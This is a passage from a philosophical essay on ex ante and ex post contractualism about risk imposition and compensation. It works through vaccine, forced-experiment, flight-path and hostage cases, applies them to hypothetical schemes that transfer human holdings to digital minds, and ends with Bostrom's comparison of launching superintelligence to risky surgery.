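| Selective | Full health for 999,000 children, certain death for 1,000 whose genes stop the vaccine from working | 1,000 deaths, and everybody knows whose |

Frick calls the children who die after the risky vaccine luckless, and those who die after the selective one doomed. Rüger scores full health as 10, death as 0 and life with a paralysed leg as 8. The sure vaccine is then worth 8 to each child and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so every child has better prospects with the risky one. The selective vaccine is worth 10 to most children and 0 to the doomed. Choosing it over the sure vaccine would make each doomed child lose 8, which is more than the 2 that any other child would lose if we chose the sure one instead. Frick therefore prefers the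 risky vaccine to the sure one, and the sure one to the selective one.

Ex post contractualists would choose the sure vaccine over the other two. The chance that the risky vaccine works for every child is less than one in 10⁴³⁴, so some child will die, and that child will have a much stronger complaint than a child on crutches. Rüger expects ex post contractualists to be indifferent between the risky and the selective vaccine. Frick thinks this is a mistake, because knowing that some child will die is different from knowing which child will die.

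Frick's main argument starts by supposing that only Clara has the virus. It makes sense to give her the risky vaccine, since escaping certain paralysis in one leg is worth a one in a thousand risk of death. Now suppose a second child is in the same position and can be treated at no extra cost. The children aren't competing for anything, so if the risky vaccine was right for Clara, it should be right for both. We can repeat this step until there are a million children.

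Ex post contractualists have to say that this goes wrong somewhere. Suppose they discount a luckless child's complaint by the chance that anyone dies. A luckless child loses 8 and a child with a paralysed leg loses 2, so the risky vaccine becomes impermissible when the chance of at least one death passes a quarter, which happens at the 288th child. It is hard to see how adding that child affects the other 287, whose own chances haven't changed.

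Moreau would answer as she does about the labourers and the mine, that a victim's complaint counts in full even if we don't yet know who the victim will be. Frick replies that if Clara were the only patient and died, she would have no complaint, since the gamble was a good one for her. A child who dies among the million took the same gamble. If the child's complaint is stronger than Clara's merely because someone was bound to die, then its strength depends partly on the deaths of other children in other possible outcomes. Frick sees this as adding up different people's complaints, which contractualists aren't supposed to do.

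Someone who shares Porter's doubts about gambling with a single patient can reject the argument's starting point and say that Clara would have a complaint too. The argument also assumes that everyone weighs the gamble in the same way. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that the ex ante approach doesn't account for differences in people's attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject the level of risk it allows. Some parents, for example, might well prefer their child to need crutches rather than face even a small chance of death.

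### Forced experiments and the decomposition test

Scanlon's original reason for rejecting the ex ante view is a bigger problem for Frick. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country of one million people picks 100 at random for medical experiments that will kill them, and the research then saves 10,000 others from dying young. Before the draw, each citizen has a one in 10,000 chance of dying in the experiments and a one in 100 chance of being saved by the research. Everyone's prospects improve, so the reasoning that favoured the risky vaccine seems to favour the experiments too.

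Frick's solution is the decomposition test, which Suikkanen summarises. Frick applies it to policies that people carry out in stages. It works roughly like this:

1. Divide the policy into the separate voluntary acts needed to carry it out.
2. For each act, use what is known at that time to work out how it affects each person's prospects, compared with the alternatives still available.
3. Check whether the act is justifiable to each person at that time.
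4. If any act fails, reject the whole policy, even if adopting it was in everyone's interest.

The risky vaccine passes. When we choose it, every child has better prospects than with the sure vaccine. Each child still has a 99.9 percent chance of full health when the nurse gives the injection. After that, the virus kills the unlucky children, and nobody does anything more to them. If a blood test on the morning of the injection showed that the risky vaccine would fail for a particular child, we could no longer justify to her giving it instead of the sure one.

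The forced experiments fail when they are carried out. The vote to adopt them passes, since everyone gains, and so does the draw, but then someone has to hold down a woman who was selected. If the experiment goes ahead, she will almost certainly die, while calling it off would deprive each of the other citizens of a one in 100 chance of rescue, so her complaint is about a hundred times as strong as any of theirs.

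*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, by the philosopher Bastian Steuwer, applies the test to a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for it. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, only one pilot in four survived his missions. Someone proposed that the pilots draw lots. Half would fly out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would stay behind. Each pilot's chance of survival would have risen from one in four to one in two. The base rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks it was right to. The plan fails the test at the point when the commanders order a pilot to take off in a plane they know can't come back.

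The plan would have improved every pilot's prospects, and more of them would have lived. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours it, as it favours the experiments. Frick gives up a lot by adding the decomposition test, because he can no longer hold that we should always choose what improves everyone's prospects, only that we should do so when nobody will have to do something unjustifiable to a particular person later. A supporter of ex ante Pareto will ask how pilots can have a complaint against a plan that would have doubled their chances of survival.

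The test's result also depends on what the people carrying out a policy know. Steuwer imagines a version of the story in which the pilots draw lots but neither they nor their commanders know which planes have a load. Any pilot who discovers that his plane is empty flies to another base. When the order to take off comes, each pilot, as far as anyone knows, has an even chance of survival, which is better than one in four. Since Frick's version of the test uses chances based on the available evidence, it may allow the order. Steuwer thinks this is just as objectionable as the original plan.

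### Miners, and what else matters

Frick doesn't think that justifiability to each person settles every question. In another of his cases, a miner is trapped in a collapsed shaft and will die unless we spend all our money rescuing him. With the same money we could make the mine safer and reduce the risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of the 100 other people who work there, which we would expect to save two lives. The trapped man has a complaint about certain death, while each of the others has one about an extra 2 percentage points of risk. Frick concludes that we owe it to the trapped man to rescue him.

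But the individual complaints stay the same however many miners there are. If we rescue the trapped man, we should expect 20 deaths when there are 1,000 other miners, and 20,000 when there are a million. Frick admits that at some point we should let the man die. Contractualism can't explain why, so he supplements it with a concern for people's well-being in general. On his view, we would be failing to do something we owe the man, because too many others would die if we did it.

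Rüger objects that ex post contractualists can supplement their theory in the same way. They can say that the sure vaccine has the smallest complaints against it, but that a million paralysed legs are too great a harm to accept, so we should choose the risky one. If both sides may bring in total welfare whenever their theory gives an unattractive answer, it becomes unclear what the theory is for. He also denies that ex post contractualists must abandon the trapped man. The chance that at least two of the 100 miners will die without the safety work is only about 60 percent, and their view doesn't require them to treat an expected death as a certain one.

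Frick's concession also makes the forced experiments harder to rule out. If 20,000 unknown miners can outweigh one known man, it isn't obvious why 10,000 unknown patients can't outweigh 100 people whom the lottery has picked. Frick could plausibly answer that killing people is worse than failing to rescue them, but that answer relies on a distinction between harming and not helping, which isn't part of the decomposition test.

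### Does it matter whether we know who will be harmed?

Michael Otsuka defends a version of Moreau's view in *Risking Life and Limb* (2015), using a sequence of cases that Steuwer reports. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions unless the government stops it. One way of stopping it will cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The other puts 40 million Californians at risk.

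- In Dust, the Californians breathe in a cloud that is harmless to everyone except one person with a particular gene, who will die. Nobody knows who has the gene.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky releases a ball that will kill exactly one Californian, and nothing determines in advance whom it will hit.
- In Guns, each Californian has a gun pointed at them, which has an independent one in 40 million chance of going off.

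In all three cases a Californian's risk, on the evidence, is one in 40 million, which is smaller than many risks people take without thinking. If we discount complaints by that figure, as Frick does, we should spare Bob's leg and let someone die. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel, because all those small risks end up as one person's death. He doesn't reach this by adding up 40 million tiny complaints, which would also allow us to leave a man in agony so that millions could watch a football match, even though nobody suffers the sum of the fans' annoyance.

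Guns is harder, because there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will die. If only a guaranteed death counts in full, then Guns is permissible and Wheel isn't, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Steuwer gives a reason to distrust this distinction. Suppose a coin toss will benefit one person and harm another, and we call it impermissible because someone is sure to be harmed. If the coin could very occasionally land on its edge and harm nobody, the harm would no longer be guaranteed, but the toss would be no easier to justify.

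Ex post contractualists could instead discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that anyone is harmed. Steuwer argues that this leads to trouble too. In his case Gas, a policy carries a one in 40 million chance that every Californian will die. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the worst-off person's discounted complaint is tiny, so the policy is permissible. This approach therefore gives statistical deaths far less weight when they would happen all together than when they would happen one at a time.

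The size of the group also starts to matter. In another case, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that has an independent one in 40 million chance of killing each person. For the whole state, the chance of at least one death is 63 percent, which may be enough to forbid the chemical. For Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, it is just over 1 percent, which may not be enough. So each county could add the chemical to its own water without wronging anyone, while the state would wrong someone by doing the same thing everywhere.

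The standard scheme has the same problem if each person's draw is independent. An ex post contractualist who discounts would let a single household take the gamble, because it is a good bet. He would forbid one organiser to enter all 1,000 households, because someone would be almost certain to lose 10, while nobody would forgo more than 2 if the scheme were cancelled. But he would allow a thousand separate organisers to enter one household each.

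Rüger, who sides with the ex post view, argues that Frick's view has a worse problem. Suppose doctors tested all million children for the gene that makes the selective vaccine useless, and then a computer failure destroyed the results. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving with this vaccine, so Frick has to treat it like the risky one. Suppose there is also a second vaccine of the same kind, which would fail for a different thousand children. We choose the first, and then someone recovers its test results. Frick would have to object to the first vaccine but not the second. Rüger thinks switching would be absurd, since a different thousand children would die instead.

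In Rüger's main example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the others of extra-heavy glass. You must tell him either to fire at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or to fire at the other 25, where flying glass will disfigure the hostages and lower each one's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill them all. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her, since no one else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

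Suppose the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected welfare is 25/26 × 10, or 9.62. If he fires at the heavy boxes, it is 9.52. Frick therefore has to tell him to kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make any difference. Frick's answer also depends on the number of hostages, even though the size of each injury doesn't. He would save the person in the ordinary box if there were 19 people in the heavy boxes, but not if there were 21. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up that contractualism was meant to prevent.

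The decomposition test doesn't help here, because there is only one decision and nobody learns who is in the box before the shot. A concern for general well-being doesn't help either, because sparing 25 people a loss of 0.5 each is worth 12.5, more than the 10 that the victim loses. Frick could accept the result and point out that each hostage would have wanted you to choose this way, which may be enough for anyone persuaded by the vaccine case.

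### Two attempts to meet in the middle

Steuwer's own view, objective ex ante contractualism, keeps Frick's focus on prospects but changes whose prospects count. In Dust, somebody already has the gene. We can't name her, but "the Californian with the gene" picks out one particular person, and the cloud is certain to kill her. She therefore has a full complaint, so Bob should lose his leg. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" doesn't yet pick out anyone. Each Californian really does have a one in 40 million chance of being hit, so Steuwer thinks we may spin the wheel.

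He explains this by imagining the president trying to justify the decision to the victim beforehand. She could speak to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, or to "the Californian with the gene, whoever you are", and either way she would be addressing one person. Before the wheel spins, there is no such person to address. Bob could ask for whose sake he had to lose his leg, and there would never be an answer, because if we take his leg the wheel never spins.

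Steuwer also argues that his view explains when hypothetical consent counts. If each child would accept a vaccine only because she doesn't know whether her genes make it deadly for her, her acceptance carries little weight, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would agree. If the risk is truly random, people could know every fact about themselves and still accept, so the argument that starts from a single patient works for these cases.

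Rüger doubts that objective chances exist. Steuwer replies that whether an outcome is settled depends on the level at which we describe it. The exact force on a coin may determine how it lands, but nobody can choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. A person can only choose to flip it, which leaves the result open. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled and the even odds reflect only our ignorance. The result of a lottery that picks the people with the earliest birthdays is never open, even if the organiser doesn't know when anyone was born.

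A drawback of this answer is that whether we may give a million people a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect depends on whether the side effect comes from a random mutation or from a gene that some of them already have. Steuwer accepts this, because in the second case we would be dooming someone. He also accepts that if the wheel released ten balls, we should still spare Bob's leg even though ten people would die. He adds that if enough people would die, we may have to depart from contractualism, just as people who believe in rights usually allow exceptions to avert a catastrophe. Frick makes a similar concession.

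Suikkanen judges complaints ex post, but lets people object to the risks they have lived under as well as to the harms they suffer. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does, he can also complain about being shot. One person's complaints may be combined, since this doesn't add up complaints across people. A child who gets the sure vaccine can complain about her paralysed leg and also about having faced a 100 percent risk of it. A child killed by the risky vaccine can complain about dying but has only a tiny risk to add. If risks count for enough, the first child's combined complaint is stronger, and the risky vaccine is the better choice.

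Suikkanen gives no figures for how much expected losses would have to count, but suppose a person's complaint is her loss, compared with how she would have done under the alternative, plus a weight w times her expected loss. The child with the paralysed leg then has a complaint of 2 + 1.998w and the luckless child has one of 8 + 0.008w, so the risky vaccine is permissible if w is above about 3. For separate losses, someone denied the scheme has a complaint of 2 + 1.8w and someone ruined by it has one of 10 + w, so the scheme is permissible only if w is above 10. A weight between about 3 and 10 would therefore allow the risky vaccine and forbid the standard scheme, which many people might find about right.

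It is harder to believe that the weight could be as high as 3. A child on crutches would then have a stronger complaint than a child who died, mostly because she had been certain to lose the use of her leg, which is the harm she has already complained about. Suikkanen also says that for any view of such cases, some version of his theory fits it. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it means we have to decide the cases before choosing the weight.

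Suikkanen doesn't need the decomposition test for the forced experiments. The people who undergo them can object to the pain, the risk, and the violation of their autonomy. He thinks these complaints together outweigh those of patients who die for lack of the research, and defenders of his view have to assume that they do.

Some critics think the whole project fails. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles turn out to be aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk. Views that discount complaints by probability avoid the second objection, since they permit driving and flying, but the opaque boxes case suggests that the first applies to Frick's view. Rüger surveys the debate in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025), published in *Philosophy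 Compass*.

### The knock on the door

Suppose the organiser of the standard scheme runs the version with separate losses as a lottery. He draws a hundred names and sends officials to take the losers' holdings for the digital minds. Adopting the scheme improves everyone's prospects, and the draw itself takes nothing from anyone. But when the officials reach a loser's house, she stands to lose 10, whereas each winner would lose only 2 even if sparing her meant cancelling the whole scheme. By then the losers have been identified, so the seizure fails the decomposition test for the same reason that the version with named losers fails from the start.

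The organiser could instead have each human hand over her holdings to the digital minds at the beginning, in exchange for a share in one of 1,000 separate projects, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The transfer happens while everyone's prospects are still good, and the losers are ruined when their projects fail. Nobody has to take anything from a person already known to have lost. Like the risky vaccine, this arrangement passes.

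A scheme in which everyone would lose together can also pass or fail. If all 1,000 buy into a single project with a 10 percent chance of failure, the scheme passes. If a single draw goes against humanity and officials then seize everyone's property, the scheme fails even more clearly than the lottery, because there are no human winners who would be worse off if the officials did not act.

| How the humans lose | Frick's test | Steuwer's objective view |
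|---|---|---|
| The organiser picks 100 people openly, and takes their holdings | Fails at the start | Fails at the start |
| A draw picks 100 people, and officials then take their holdings | Fails at the seizure | Fails at the seizure |
| Each human buys into a separate project, and about one in ten fails by chance | Passes | Passes |
| The same, but 100 of the projects already have fatal flaws that nobody can detect | Passes | Fails at the start |
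| Everyone buys into one project that has a 10 percent chance of failing | Passes | Passes |
| A draw goes against everyone, and officials then take everything | Fails at the seizure | Fails at the seizure |

The fourth row matters more if the digital minds running the projects can tell which projects have the flaws. Humans might still regard every project as a fair gamble, but the digital minds would know who was going to be ruined, and it would be hard to call those people unlucky on either view.

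Passing the decomposition test by changing the order of events may seem too easy. An organiser could also build a machine that draws a name and empties that person's account in one step, with nobody acting after he switches it on. This would work like Otsuka's wheel, and both Frick and Steuwer would seem to have to allow it. Yet few people would think better of the forced experiments if a machine grabbed the subjects off the street at random. If so, the test misses part of what is wrong with the experiments, perhaps that they use people's bodies without their agreement.

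When property is at stake, though, someone usually has to act after the machine has run. A virus can kill a child without anyone doing anything more, but a woman whose house now belongs to a digital mind will go on living in it until someone evicts her. If she has lost her savings, a court will have to refuse to return them. These further acts affect a person who has already been identified. The projects have less of this problem, because the humans gave up their holdings before anyone had lost. Some of them may still have to leave their homes later, so it would be better for the organiser to have them move out before anyone loses.

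Frick's appeal to other values could reopen the question for schemes that fail. If a great enough loss of life can outweigh what we owe to a trapped miner, then perhaps a great enough gain for digital minds can outweigh what we owe to a hundred humans. Humans would then lose some of the protection against being outnumbered that the ban on adding up complaints gave them. The cases may not be comparable when the gain is extra welfare for minds that are already doing well, since Frick's example concerns people who will die. But digital minds facing deletion could make the same claim as those people.

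Even the schemes that pass may leave the losers owed something. Nir Eyal suggested that the plan for the pilots was wrong because their own commanders would be killing them. Steuwer disagrees. He imagines that sabotage has left some planes with too little fuel, and that the commanders can call them back but don't. He thinks this is no better, which suggests that failing to help people whose fate we know can also be unjustifiable to them. The hundred people whose projects failed are in a similar position. They now have nothing, everyone knows who they are, and if each of the 900 winners gave up one unit of welfare, every loser would have nine.

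## The farmer under the flight path, and payment before or after the loss

The 900 winners might reply that they owe the losers nothing, because the losers' good chance of winning was itself compensation, as Posner argued about drivers. Endörfer examines a simpler version of this defence, in which everyone gets a little cash in advance and the victim has no chance of gaining anything else.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

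Jeb is an Amish farmer who will never fly because his community avoids much modern technology. He lives under a busy flight path and loses his left arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. He could not have avoided it. Endörfer, who takes the case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, supposes that ten million people get nothing from air travel and each run the same lifetime risk of one in a million. About ten of them are likely to be hit, and the chance that none are is about one in 22,000.

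Ex ante contractualists permit the flights, because a one in a million risk of losing an arm is a smaller burden than never flying. Endörfer asks what we owe Jeb afterwards. He uses "compensation" to mean any benefit we owe to a victim, whether or not anyone wronged the victim.

He compares two plans. One pays $500,000 to each person the debris injures, which he assumes fully compensates for the harm, and nothing to anyone else. The other pays all ten million people fifty cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more. Both plans are worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, and both should cost about $5 million.

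Endörfer thinks Jeb clearly should get the $500,000 and that ex ante contractualists can't explain why. They ask only whether a person could reasonably reject a plan given her prospects, and each person's prospects are the same under both plans. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, all ten million people, including Jeb, have better prospects under the plan that leaves him with a dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

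Ex ante contractualists can explain why Jeb should get something. If a rule with payments costs society no more than a rule without them, anyone at risk can reject the rule without payments because it gives her worse prospects. But this argument supports paying Jeb fifty cents in advance just as well as it supports compensating him after a loss.

They could also point out that fifty cents is the fair price of an insurance policy that pays $500,000. If Jeb could have bought one but spent the money on something else, he looks more like Posner's driver, who saved the premium and took her chances. But hardly any insurer would sell a fifty-cent policy, and many people under the flight path would never think of buying one. Endörfer goes further and says that even if Jeb had chosen the advance payment himself, it would be callous to tell him we owe him nothing more.

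### Aid, fear and caution

Ex ante contractualists could say that Jeb should get help as well as his fifty cents, since people have a duty to help someone who is badly hurt when they can do so with little sacrifice. Endörfer asks how much help. A ride to hospital and emergency treatment would still leave Jeb without his earnings or a working prosthesis, although we could easily have given him much more. If the help is worth about $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and would then have no reason to ban flying. The ex ante view would lose the important advantage of forbidding less.

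Giving up that advantage seems acceptable. The two views would still disagree about Frick's risky vaccine, since no aid can bring back a dead child. Frick's decomposition test may also justify generous help. Suppose there are 50 million passengers. Once Jeb is injured, refusing to pay him costs him $500,000, while paying all ten victims costs each passenger ten cents. If refusing counts as one of the acts that make up the policy, nobody could justify it to Jeb, whatever he received beforehand.

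Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, defends a duty to compensate the people a risk actually harms. One of her reasons, which Endörfer discusses, is that guaranteed compensation would spare everyone at risk some fear. He answers that most people live with risks of this size without much fear, and that a slightly larger advance payment would make up for any fear they do feel.

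People also tend to be cautious, and a cautious farmer might prefer the guarantee of $500,000 to fifty cents in hand. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would change her mind, and mentions $10,000, but far less would probably be enough. Suppose she owns the equivalent of $600,000, losing her arm would be like losing $500,000 of it, and she values wealth by its logarithm. An advance payment of about $1.08 would then give her the same expected utility as full insurance.

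The people who pay might object to the expense. At $10,000 per recipient, advance payments would total $100 billion, against $5 million for compensating only the actual victims. Endörfer replies that contractualists must consider each payer's share rather than the total, and that this share will be small if enough people contribute. That isn't convincing at $10,000 per recipient, because each of the 50 million passengers would owe $2,000. But at $1.08 per recipient, each passenger would owe about 22 cents instead of the ten cents needed to compensate only the victims. The extra 12 cents is hardly grounds for a serious complaint. Endörfer adds that there could be more victims than expected, which might make advance payments cheaper than compensating victims afterward.

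We could also do both, paying everyone fifty cents and each victim another $500,000. Endörfer points out that this is worth a dollar to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer it to a dollar for everybody and nothing more for the victims.

### What payment makes permissible

Ex post contractualists consider the position of whoever the debris will injure, so they have a direct reason to want that person paid. Payment also lets them permit flights that they would otherwise ban. Suppose that never flying would be as bad for a keen traveller as losing $20,000. If Jeb gets $300,000, he is still worse off by the equivalent of $200,000, and his complaint outweighs the traveller's. If he gets more than $480,000, the traveller would lose more from a ban than Jeb still loses from the flights, so the flights may go ahead. So ex post contractualists will usually ask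 for close to full compensation, and Endörfer thinks their view therefore forbids less than critics suppose.

He doesn't think payment excuses everything. If someone points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at your legs and pulls the trigger, they wrong you even if they pay in full for any injury. Contractualists can object to this treatment as well as to the harm. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm imagines a bully who keeps attacking the same person and pays in full each time, as if compensation were the price of an attack.

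Hayenhjelm also doubts that we can infer a victim's consent from her ending up as well off as before. Someone may prefer the situation she was in even if the new one is equally good for her on most measures. The woman who lost the house her grandparents built could be back at welfare 10 in a comfortable flat and still mind the loss very much.

Payment also fails if it costs so much that the payers can object too, and ex post contractualists will then tend to ban the activity. No payment can make up for death. If the debris would kill someone like Jeb, Endörfer's view forbids the flights, since no passenger stands to lose anything comparable. He makes an exception when a ban would kill more people. If speeding ambulances run over one person and save two who would otherwise die, a contractualist can let the second life saved break the tie. Endörfer accepts that his view is demanding, and suggests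 that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people who can't afford to fly or don't want to.

Sometimes compensation can be adequate only if it is paid before the loss. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case in which scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits until she is dying, hardly any sum will be enough. But she might have accepted the small extra risk for a moderate payment before the exposure, and the scientists can pay her that amount before any cancer develops.

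The case comes from the philosopher David McCarthy, who thinks we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. On his theory, anyone who does so must compensate us for the risk itself, either by paying its expected cost at once or by guaranteeing to pay for the harm if it happens. Someone who holds the guarantee and is never harmed has still received full compensation. So his theory alone can't justify paying Jeb the $500,000 rather than the fifty cents either. Handfield and Pisciotta note that guarantees usually work better because courts can more easily find out who was injured than how much risk each person faced. But in Jeb's case we know the risk exactly.

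### Conditions on permissible risk

Kumar, whose *Risking and Wronging* appeared in 2015, also defends air travel on ex ante grounds. He thinks people under the flight paths couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allows it if airlines have to take proper care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer finds this puzzling, because on the ex ante view flying would still be permissible if neither care nor compensation were possible. He adopts Cai's explanation that people can reasonably reject a risk if others could get a similar benefit at a lower risk. That justifies inspecting the planes and some kind of payment, but not Kumar's condition that the payment go to those who are actually injured.

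Cai makes that condition explicit. Anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee that its victims get enough to reduce their harm to a reasonable extent, and everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost. She notes that many everyday risks are by-products of how a society chooses to organise itself, and treats social insurance as a fair way to share them.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, instead thinks regulators should allow a socially useful but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Suppose a factory's pollution gives each of a million people a one in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, and cheaper goods make the risk worthwhile for every one of them. He would allow the pollution, although about two people will die, and so would an official who adds up costs and benefits. They disagree only when some people can expect to lose.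 Morgan-Knapp suspects he could expect to lose from fracking, because it might pollute his area and nobody would pay to drill on his small plot. He thinks the companies would wrong him by going ahead on those terms, even if fracking benefited society as a whole.

This need not give every Amish farmer a veto over aviation, because Morgan-Knapp would have the winners share their gains until nobody can expect to lose. A tax on flights could pay for Amish schools or medical care. Gas companies could give cash to everyone living near a well, accept liability for accidents that weren't their fault, or pay into a fund for future victims. They could also buy bonds in advance that cover the worst possible damage, and the bondholders would eventually get back whatever the victims didn't need. These arrangements would treat an injured person very differently, but any of them can satisfy his condition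 by raising her prospects enough. In Jeb's case, a payment just above fifty cents would satisfy it.

Morgan-Knapp considers the objection that companies will find it cheapest to impose risks on the poor, because a given sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. He replies that past injustice may entitle people to a larger share of society's resources overall, but that how to regulate a particular risk is a separate question. The same problem would arise if humans became much poorer than digital minds, since a sum that digital minds would hardly miss might then be enough to make a serious risk worthwhile for a human.

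Under the standard scheme everyone's expected welfare rises to 10.8, so a regulator following Morgan-Knapp would allow it without payments, whether the losses were separate or common. He would stop the version with named losers because those hundred people's expected welfare falls to 0, but he would allow it if they received enough to bring them back to 10.

### Restoring the hundred losers

This example assumes that people can transfer welfare as they transfer money. With separate losses, the winners gain 1,800 in total, and it takes 1,000 to bring the hundred losers back to 10. If each winner transfers 1.11, the losers are back where they started and each winner still has about 10.9.

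| Arrangement | Each loser ends at | Each winner ends at | Expected welfare of each person beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners pay nothing | 0 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Each winner pays 1 | 9 | 11 | 10.8 |
| Winners restore the losers | 10 | 10.89 | 10.8 |
| Everyone ends up equal | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The last column is the same in every row, so someone who judges only by prospects has no reason to prefer one of these arrangements to another. The callousness objection therefore applies here too. In one way the losers have a weaker complaint than Jeb, because they stood to gain from the scheme and he gained nothing from the planes. But Jeb has his fifty cents, while the losers had only a chance of gaining and did not gain.

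An ex post contractualist could allow the scheme once each winner pays 1, because a loser is then 1 worse off than before and a winner would also lose 1 if the organiser cancelled the scheme. But a loser at 9 can still object, since restoring all hundred losers to 10 would take only another 0.11 from each winner. The same reasoning seems to extend past 10, since moving from full restoration to equal shares would give each loser 0.8 and take about 0.09 from each winner. Endörfer's compensation stops at 10 because it is meant to undo the harm. For people who all faced the same odds on the same terms, equal shares may be fairer.

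It is hard to justify leaving the losers with nothing if the winners can restore them and still be better off than before. Posner's argument doesn't justify it, because everyone's prospects are just as good when the winners pay. The benefit to digital minds doesn't either, because they keep the losers' holdings in both cases. Transfers may be wasteful, but even if 44 percent of what the winners paid were lost in transfer, they could restore every loser without falling below 10. If each person drew separately, the winners could still restore every loser, assuming no waste, unless more than 166 people lost, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

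Another worry is that people who know they will be compensated may become careless. In a lottery there is nothing to be careful about. If the humans instead buy shares in projects that digital minds run, the digital minds are mostly the ones who need to be careful, and they would have more reason to be if they had to pay part of the losers' compensation. Cai's principle would make them contribute anyway, since they benefit from the risk.

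The best justification for leaving the losers uncompensated is that they chose to go without compensation. The organiser could offer everyone a place in a pool in which the winners fully compensate the losers. Someone who stays out because she wants the full 12 has a much weaker complaint if she ends up with nothing, though the others might still have to keep her from starving. This justification doesn't work for infants or anyone else the organiser never asked.

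### When every human loses

If all the humans lose together, restoring them takes 10,000 units and none of them has anything left to give. In the 90 percent case they gain 2,000 units in total, but they can't transfer any of that to the case where they lose. They would need someone to accept payment if they won and pay them if they lost, and only the digital minds could do that. On fair terms, each human would pay 1.11 units after a win and receive 10 after a loss. She would then have 10.89 or 10 units respectively, the same as in the lottery when the winners restore the losers.

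Contractualists may have less reason to insist on such a guarantee here than in the lottery. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) distinguishes positions that we know some actual person will be in from positions that might turn out to be empty, such as that of a ruined human under a common loss. The demand for compensation may therefore be weakest in the version where the most people could need it, at least until the draw goes badly and a thousand ruined people have a claim to help.

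By then, helping the humans might take very little of the digital minds' wealth. If the humans' former holdings had grown a hundredfold, one percent of them would be enough to restore every human to 10. The humans could then say to the digital minds what Jeb can say to the passengers.

The digital minds could try to avoid this by paying in advance. Suppose they first offer to restore the humans free of charge after a loss, so that each human ends up with 12 or 10 and expects 11.8. They then offer instead a prize of 13.2 with a 90% chance, and nothing after a loss. Each human now expects 0.9 × 13.2 = 11.88, so the second offer gives every human a better prospect, even though it leaves all of them with nothing in one case out of ten. Someone who judges only by prospects would have to recommend it.

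Restoring the humans also requires a loss that payment can undo. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair risk when the losses are reversible but necessarily fails when they are irreversible, so society has to regulate such risks fairly in advance. Digital minds could return houses and savings, but they couldn't bring back people who had starved in the meantime. If they refused to pay, property losses would become irreversible too.

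Morgan-Knapp's bonds would avoid relying on goodwill, because the money would be set aside before anyone took the risk. But covering the worst case of a common loss takes 10,000 units, which is everything the humans have at the start. If nobody else owns much yet, the humans would have to provide the bond themselves, and a full bond would leave them nothing to gamble with. They could instead stake only part of what they own. If each person staked half, with gains and losses half as large, she would end up at 11 or 5. Her expected welfare would be 10.4 instead of 10.8, and she would be sure of at least 5 without any payment from the digital minds.

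## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery

A person can risk half her property and be sure of keeping the rest, but she can't risk only half her life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, as a gamble with the lives of everyone alive. The launch might lead to medicine that keeps people young and healthy for centuries, or everyone may die. Bostrom, who co-wrote the proposal to give digital minds 99.99 percent of resources, argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

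Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like surgery for advanced heart disease than like Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. In this comparison everybody is already a patient, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

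Bostrom limits the argument in several ways. He takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds with moral status. Finally, he says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence will arrive. Within these limits, his argument is ex ante, like the organiser's. A single draw decides everyone's fate, as in the common loss version of the standard scheme, and each person is supposed to have better prospects with the gamble than without it.

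### The break-even rule

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes that people would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, whatever their age. They would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

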